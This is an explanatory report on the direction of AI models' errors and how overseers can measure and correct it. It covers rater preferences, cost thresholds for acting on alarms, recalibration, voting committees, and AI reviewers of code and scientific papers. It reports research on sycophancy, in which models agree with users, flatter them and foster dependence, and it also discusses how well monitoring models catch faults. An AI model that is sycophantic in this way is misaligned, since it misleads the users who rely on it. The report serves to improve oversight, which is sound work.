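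In a later study, *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 retellings by Gemini 3 Flash, with an instruction to share the important parts. Emotional texts became less intense, and morally charged negative emotions faded the most. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model heightens drama whenever it retells something. It doesn't directly contradict the 2023 result, though, because a calm text can still contain all the bad news.

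One of the texts was an invented news story about a plan to renovate three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details, and on average about 9 survived. The town's name survived in every chain, while hedges, quotations and people's claims mostly disappeared within a few steps. The most dramatic part of the story, a councillor's warning about cost overruns, belonged to these short-lived categories. If the models were trying to tell a good story, they would have kept the dispute. But the same categories included the library director's praise for the plan, so this isn't a clean comparison of good and bad news.

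They also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point certainty scale, and all ended close to 4.4. The most tentative versions gained up to 1.8 points and the most assertive lost up to 2.6. This pull toward the middle can look like a lean in one direction if most test texts start on the same side of the middle, as with judges that avoid the ends of a scale.

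Ghafouri and Ferrara's results all come from one model and one instruction, and the library test used a single story. A request for a lively retelling might have produced much more drama. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) offers a better design for measuring the direction of change. It started chains from 20 human-written texts, chosen to cover a range of positivity and toxicity, and gave the models three tasks.

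### What human ratings reward

Post-training could push a model toward dramatic conclusions if the people who rate its answers prefer them. Developers often show raters two answers and ask which is better. They then train a *reward model* to predict these choices, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly. Raters who can't check the facts may judge an answer by how impressive or agreeable it sounds.

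Even a slight preference can have a large effect. In a common form of this training, the best-scoring assistant gives one answer over another with these odds:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(d ÷ β)

Here d is the difference in reward between the two answers, and β controls how closely the assistant has to stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and raters prefer the more striking one 55 percent of the time. The usual formula for turning choices into rewards gives d = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the striking answer by about 7.4, so an assistant that used to give it half the time would now give it 88 percent of the time. If β is 0.5, it would give it only 60 percent of the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a slight preference among raters could make an assistant strongly favour striking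 answers.

There is good evidence that raters reward agreement. Balani and Panda describe research by Sharma and colleagues that traced part of models' sycophancy to preference data in which people favoured agreement over correctness. Ye and colleagues report that further training on artificial examples can reduce sycophancy, and that training models to be warm and empathetic makes them substantially more sycophantic. Both of these results show that training can change how sycophantic a model is, but only the research on preference data is direct evidence about what raters reward.

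Users may reward agreement with continued use as well as high ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had people discuss real conflicts in their lives with an AI model. Sycophantic answers made them more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more eager to keep using the model. A developer who trained a model on satisfaction or repeat visits would therefore risk encouraging sycophancy.

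None of these studies tests whether raters prefer *striking* answers. A simple experiment would show raters pairs of answers matched for accuracy, length and politeness, with one erring toward alarm and the other toward reassurance. If raters preferred the alarming answers, researchers could then train two copies of the same base model, one on the original ratings and one on ratings adjusted to remove that preference. A difference between the copies' signed errors would be strong evidence that ratings cause the lean.

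Comparisons of existing base models and assistants have produced mixed results. In OptimismBench, post-training raised the combined estimates for an outcome and its opposite in some model families and lowered them in others. In the simulated conflicts described earlier, the most violent model was GPT-4-Base, which had no post-training. This is consistent with models learning a tendency toward drama from their training text and post-training removing some of it, but it is a single result from an old model.

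### Which cause predicts which pattern

The proposed causes predict different errors, so a well-designed test can separate them.

| Possible cause | Predicted errors | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user's view | Toward whatever the user believes, dramatic or dull, and few under a neutral request | Reverse the user's stated view |
| Flattery | Upward on self-importance, and upward on novelty for the user's own ideas | Present the same idea as a stranger's |
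| A request for something striking | Toward strong results, whichever side they favour | Ask for "the main result" instead of "the most compelling" one |
| Storytelling learned from text | Upward on alarm even under a neutral request, and already present in the base model | Present the same facts as a story and as a table |
| Raters' taste for striking answers | Upward under a neutral request, and stronger after post-training | Change the ratings and retrain the same base model |
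| A pull toward the middle | Upward on dull cases and downward on dramatic ones | Report errors separately at each true level |

Some of these causes can work together. Ratings that reward agreement, for instance, would explain how a model became sycophantic. Several causes can also be present in one conversation. A user who excitedly announces a breakthrough has stated a view, invited praise and supplied the beginning of a good story, so we can't tell from delusional spirals which of these matters most.

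A more informative case is one where the user has a moderately new idea but is convinced it is old. A model that agrees too readily with the user's view will rate the idea's novelty too low, while one that flatters the user or leans toward a good story will rate it too high.

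## Using error direction in oversight

An overseer who knows which way a model's errors lean still has to decide what to do about a particular answer. The decision depends on how likely the danger is and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, A the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. The expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × A is less than p × M, which rearranges to

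p > A ÷ (A + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the overseer should act when danger is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer should act when the probability of danger is above 10 percent. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Elkan.

### When a lean changes the decision

In a hypothetical example, a company's model reads its server logs and reports a 15 percent chance that an intruder has broken in. Shutting the server down when there is no intruder would cost $2,000, and leaving an intruder inside would cost $18,000, so a shutdown is justified when the chance of an intruder is above 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 18,000) = 10 percent. Taken at face value, the model's report justifies a shutdown.

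But the company has checked a random sample of past reports, and when the model gave a figure of about 15 percent, there was an intruder only 6 percent of the time. At 6 percent, the expected cost of a shutdown is 0.94 × $2,000 = $1,880 and the expected cost of leaving the server on is 0.06 × $18,000 = $1,080, so the company should leave it on.

It should still have someone look at the logs. If an engineer can do that for $50, the check is worthwhile when the probability of a real problem is above 50 ÷ 18,050, or about 0.3 percent. A screening tool that only decides which cases an engineer sees should therefore flag almost anything suspicious, and most of its flags will be false. Flagging that readily would be expensive in a final report that leads straight to a shutdown.

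The stated probability should be accurate in both cases. If the model inflates its estimate to be safe, and the overseer also uses a low threshold because a miss would do serious harm, that harm is counted twice.

When a model gives only a verdict, the overseer needs to know what share of its alarms are real. The model described earlier that searched 1,000 cases for 20 dangers raised 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so 27 percent were real. Acting on its alarms does more good than harm only if a miss is more than 2.7 times (49 ÷ 18) as harmful as a false alarm.

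Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI weighed these costs for a model that reviews programmers' code. Their formula also includes the time a person spends checking each finding, which is lost whether or not the finding is right. With S as the cost a correct finding saves, V as the cost of checking it and F as the extra damage from a false alarm, a finding is worth raising when

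p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

If a bug would waste an hour, checking takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 5 minutes' worth of damage, checking is worthwhile when the probability of a real bug is above (10 + 5) ÷ (60 + 5) = 23 percent. Checking for a typo that would waste only 2 minutes is never worthwhile, because the check takes longer than that even if the typo is real.

OpenAI let its code reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using one that raises too many. The team considers over-sensitivity acceptable in automated checks during training. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments, which suggests many comments were useful. That figure isn't an accuracy rate, because people sometimes ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

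### Correcting a lean

The simplest correction is to subtract the mean signed error. If a model's alarm ratings average half a level too high, the overseer lowers each one by half a level. Subtraction works badly for probabilities, because taking 9 points off an estimate of 5 percent gives −4 percent. It's better to recalibrate by replacing each stated probability with how often the danger was real when the model gave that figure, as the company did with its 15 percent. The overseer should then test the correction on fresh cases, since any correction will look good on the cases used to build it.

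An overseer may only need the total number of dangers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for this, which in the notation used earlier is

true share = (flagged share − F) ÷ (H − F)

Here H is the share of dangers the model detects and F is now its false-alarm rate. The model that flagged 67 of 1,000 cases had an H of 0.90 and an F of 0.05, so the formula correctly gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 2 percent. If the overseer had wrongly put F at 0.04, the answer would have been 3.1 percent. The overseer also can't use the formula to tell which 49 of the 67 alarms are false.

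Another method is to tell the model which way its errors lean. General warnings in the prompt have only partly worked, but in *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a measurement of its lean. The model was too strict when grading individual steps in mathematical solutions, passing 83.1 percent where human experts had passed 91.3 percent. It was shown these figures and a breakdown of where it was strictest, then graded 1,000 new steps. The gap between its pass rate and the experts' shrank from 7.8 percentage points to 0.9, and its false alarms halved. The overall figures alone worked as well as the breakdown.

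The small remaining gap is misleading. The published rates imply that GPT-5-mini missed about four in five of the unsound steps both before and after the correction. The average error is now low because the model's misses and false alarms are roughly equal in number and cancel out. Experts had rated some of the missed steps neutral rather than wrong, but a low average error clearly doesn't make the model good at checking reasoning. Murugaboopathy and colleagues conclude that the feedback changes how strict a model is, not how well it tells sound steps from unsound ones.

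They also found that feedback can over-correct a model that had no lean. Their procedure therefore gives feedback only if the gap is more than 2 points and more than twice its standard error. It then keeps the new grades only if the gap shrinks on a second set of expert-labelled steps.

### Corrections that don't carry over

A correction fitted to one task can make estimates worse on another. If a model's estimates are 10 points too high on security logs and 5 points too low on medical notes, subtracting 10 from both leaves the medical estimates 15 points too low. Earlier sections described real reversals like this, such as models that overrated urgency in multiple-choice questions but underrated it in conversation.

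Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether corrections fitted on one task work on another, using 13 model judges, most of them small, and eight kinds of task. A standard correction did harm in 34 percent of these transfers, while a simpler correction fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9 percent. In *RBCorr* (2026), fixed corrections for models' preferences among answer options succeeded in only about 10 percent of transfers to a different model or prompt and 22 percent to a different dataset.

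A correction fitted on one dataset can work on another if the errors in both lean the same way. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), such a correction sometimes beat one fitted on the target dataset itself. Cho and Koshiyama tested whether models overrate whatever a question names, and found that the choice of model explained 35 percent of the variation in scores, while the topic explained 4 percent. But every topic used the same question format, so this is weak evidence that a lean would persist across different tasks.

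Applying the same correction to two models can even leave them ranked in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying a shared correction widened that gap to 33 points (95 percent confidence interval, 19 to 49).

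The formula above explains why the correction made the estimate worse. A shared correction divides the raw gap between the two models by a single value of H − F. The published figures imply that this value was 0.38, from Qwen's answers. The raw gap of −12.7 already had the wrong sign, so dividing it by 0.38 gave an even more mistaken gap of about −33. The correction also didn't fit Gemma's answers, where H − F was only 0.09, meaning the judge could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A different method with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's advantage at 15 points. Fiedler recommends making weaker claims when the judge is this poor, instead of looking for a better formula.

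### Checking only the alarms

An overseer can also create a lean by correcting errors on one side only. The balanced model from the start of this report gave 50 alarms, 10 of them false, and 50 all-clears, 10 of them misses. If its overseer checks only the alarms, the 10 false alarms are corrected and the 10 misses remain, so the mean signed error goes from 0 to −0.10. Checking 25 alarms and 25 all-clears takes the same effort and removes about 5 errors of each kind, so the remaining errors stay balanced.

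Checking alarms and all-clears equally makes less sense when dangers are rare. In the example with 20 dangers in 1,000 cases, checking the 67 alarms would find 49 errors, while checking all 933 all-clears would find 2. The overseer should spend most of the effort on alarms in such cases, but still needs to check a random sample of all-clears to estimate how many dangers the model misses.

The problem gets worse if the overseer uses these checks to adjust the model. Raising that model's threshold to minimise its total errors would cut false alarms from 49 to 3 and raise misses from 2 to 9. An overseer who checked only alarms would see 46 fewer errors and none of the 7 new misses, and might well raise the threshold again.

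Medical researchers call the resulting distortion *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a cancer scan:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found cancer | 50 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the people with normal scans. If the biopsied patients were typical of their groups, there are about 50 cancers among people with normal scans and about 67 among people with abnormal ones, so the scan catches only 57 percent. That estimate is shaky because it depends on the five patients with normal scans whose biopsies found cancer. If there had been three instead, the figure would be 69 percent.

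One-sided checks during training can also make a model's errors lean in one direction. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a faulty checker rewarded wrong numerical answers that were close to the right one. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, training pushed the model toward overestimating or underestimating. This led to a worse outcome than accepting near misses on both sides, even though the one-sided checker initially accepted fewer wrong answers.

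### Taking a vote

Majority voting removes many independent errors but not shared ones, so it makes the remaining errors more one-sided if the shared errors mostly go one way. Suppose five models each judge 1,000 cases, half of them dangerous. In 40 of the harmless cases, the same misleading detail makes all five raise a false alarm. On each of the other 960, each model independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. A single model would average 86 false alarms and 50 missed dangers. A majority vote would reduce these to about 44 and 4, but false alarms would rise from 63 to 91 percent of all errors.

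| | False alarms | Misses | Share of errors that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| Majority of five | 44 | 4 | 91% |

The vote is much more accurate than any one model, but nearly all of its errors are false alarms. Even requiring all five models to agree would leave the 40 false alarms they all share.

Real models share many mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models estimating unfamiliar quantities tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Thirty estimates from different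 models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

A committee of AI agents is more useful if the number of votes needed for an alarm depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Choosing the number of votes this way reduced losses by 13 percent compared with majority voting, and accounting for errors the models shared brought the reduction to 16 percent. For a screening step that takes little effort, one vote in five might be enough to raise an alarm, while a disruptive shutdown might require four or five.

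### How well models review other models' work

Overseers increasingly use a second model to do the checking, whose errors also lean in one direction. In an early OpenAI study of this approach, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and recorded them, so the team knew what a good critique should find.

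CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than they did. Longer critiques listed more real bugs and more invented ones, so the team could adjust the length to balance missed bugs against invented ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer.

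Two later studies report both error rates. In *SWE-Bench++* (2025), three models and two people screened programming tasks for problems. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), models looked for faults in scientific code and in short programs that had already passed one set of tests. A program counted as flagged if the model objected in any of eight readings, or any of four for GPT-6 Astra. The last column gives the threshold measure c, where negative values mean a lean toward raising alarms.

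| Reviewer | Work reviewed | Sound work flagged | Problems missed | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Programming tasks | 62% | 8% | −0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Programming tasks | 42% | 12% | −0.50 |
| GPT-5 | Programming tasks | 15% | 63% | +0.68 |
| Senior human reviewer | Programming tasks | 31% | 1% | −0.93 |
| Lead human reviewer | Programming tasks | 31% | 4% | −0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Short programs | 16% | 70% | +0.76 |
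| GPT-6 Astra | Short programs | 11% | 67% | +0.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Scientific code, original request | 69% | 12% | −0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Scientific code, reworded request | 36% | 27% | −0.12 |

GPT-5.6 Terra leaned strongly against raising alarms on short programs and strongly toward raising them on scientific code. Most of the lean toward alarms on scientific code came from the request, which described a whole research problem although the code was only meant to perform one step of it. Terra sometimes flagged the code for not solving the whole problem. When Dong named the step in the request instead, this lean almost disappeared.

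The rates are less exact than they look. The false-alarm figures for programming tasks appear to rest on only 26 sound tasks. Many of the faults that models missed in short programs may not have been visible, because the instructions didn't specify what the program should do in those cases. Some flags counted as false alarms were also correct. In a separate test on reported results, Terra flagged 12 of 74 reports that Dong had constructed to be free of faults, and 8 of those flags identified real mistakes in the construction.

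That test also shows why a model reviewer can be useful despite its false alarms. A conventional program that traced each reported number to its source caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own files, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. Terra caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code.

### Reviewing scientific papers

AI reviewers of scientific papers seem to miss many errors and invent relatively few. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested 12 AI reviewers. When given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 percent. Detailed instructions raised Claude to 53 percent and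 Gemini to 37 percent, but barely changed GPT-5.5's result.

For most reviewers, fewer than 10 percent of complaints about unaltered papers were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30 percent false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. These are shares of complaints, not of sound passages, so they aren't comparable with the false-alarm rates in the table above. A panel of models made many of these judgements and could have missed errors that it shared with the reviewers.

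Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. But a pooled list of complaints also includes every system's false ones, which Litvak didn't count. In Dong's study of short programs, pooling 20 readings from three groups of models raised detection to 48 percent and false alarms to 36 percent.

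Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), code reviewers scored 0.847 out of 1 on artificial examples and 0.066 on real code changes. The score combines detection with the accuracy of the complaints.

### What reviewers see first

Models seem too lenient when they check their own answers. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model flagged only 9 to 13 percent of its wrong answers to hard mathematics problems. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models checking their own answers about medical images erred mostly by accepting wrong ones.

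A second model can be too quick to find fault if it sees the first one's alarm. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an auditor blamed someone in 63 percent of cases where nothing was wrong but an earlier agent had raised a false alarm, compared with only 40 percent of cases with a real defect. An overseer who wants a second opinion should probably get it before showing the reviewer the first verdict.

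Earlier work in the same conversation can also affect how readily a model reports errors. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave three models mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct. The models wrongly reported errors in 18.5, 23.2 and 69.1 percent of attempts. When the conversation already contained a completed check and repair of a different solution, these rates were 4 to 9 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length. The models had become more lenient, with no detectable improvement in telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. A reviewer tested in fresh conversations may therefore lean differently in a long working session.

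### A reporting template

A report on error direction should let an overseer apply the cost rule and decide whether the result fits a new task. Fiedler's checklist for model judges usefully adds the judge's own error rates and whether the figures are raw or corrected. The example below is invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scale | Alarm, with two levels: intruder or no intruder |
| Neutral point | What engineers found after a full investigation |
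| Both error rates | False alarms: 30 of 200 harmless cases (15%). Misses: 12 of 200 dangerous cases (6%) |
| Signed error with its interval | +0.045, with a 95% confidence interval of +0.01 to +0.08 |
| Sampling method | 200 cases drawn at random from each group, including cases the model had called harmless. In normal use, about 2% of cases are dangerous |
| Framings tested | Signed error of +0.045 for a neutral request, +0.09 when the user expects an intruder and +0.01 when the user expects none |
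| Model version | Exact version, date, prompt, tools and reasoning setting, with each case in a fresh conversation |
| Judge and correction | No model judge; raw figures |

The report should give the share of dangerous cases in normal use, because the test set contained a much higher share than the real logs do. If 2 percent of logs are dangerous, 1,000 logs would produce about 19 correct alarms and 147 false ones, so 11 percent of alarms would be real. That is just above the 10 percent threshold for a shutdown, given the costs at the start of this section. If the true false-alarm rate were 18 percent instead of 15, the share of real alarms would fall to 10 percent and neither choice would be clearly better, so the company should have an engineer look first.
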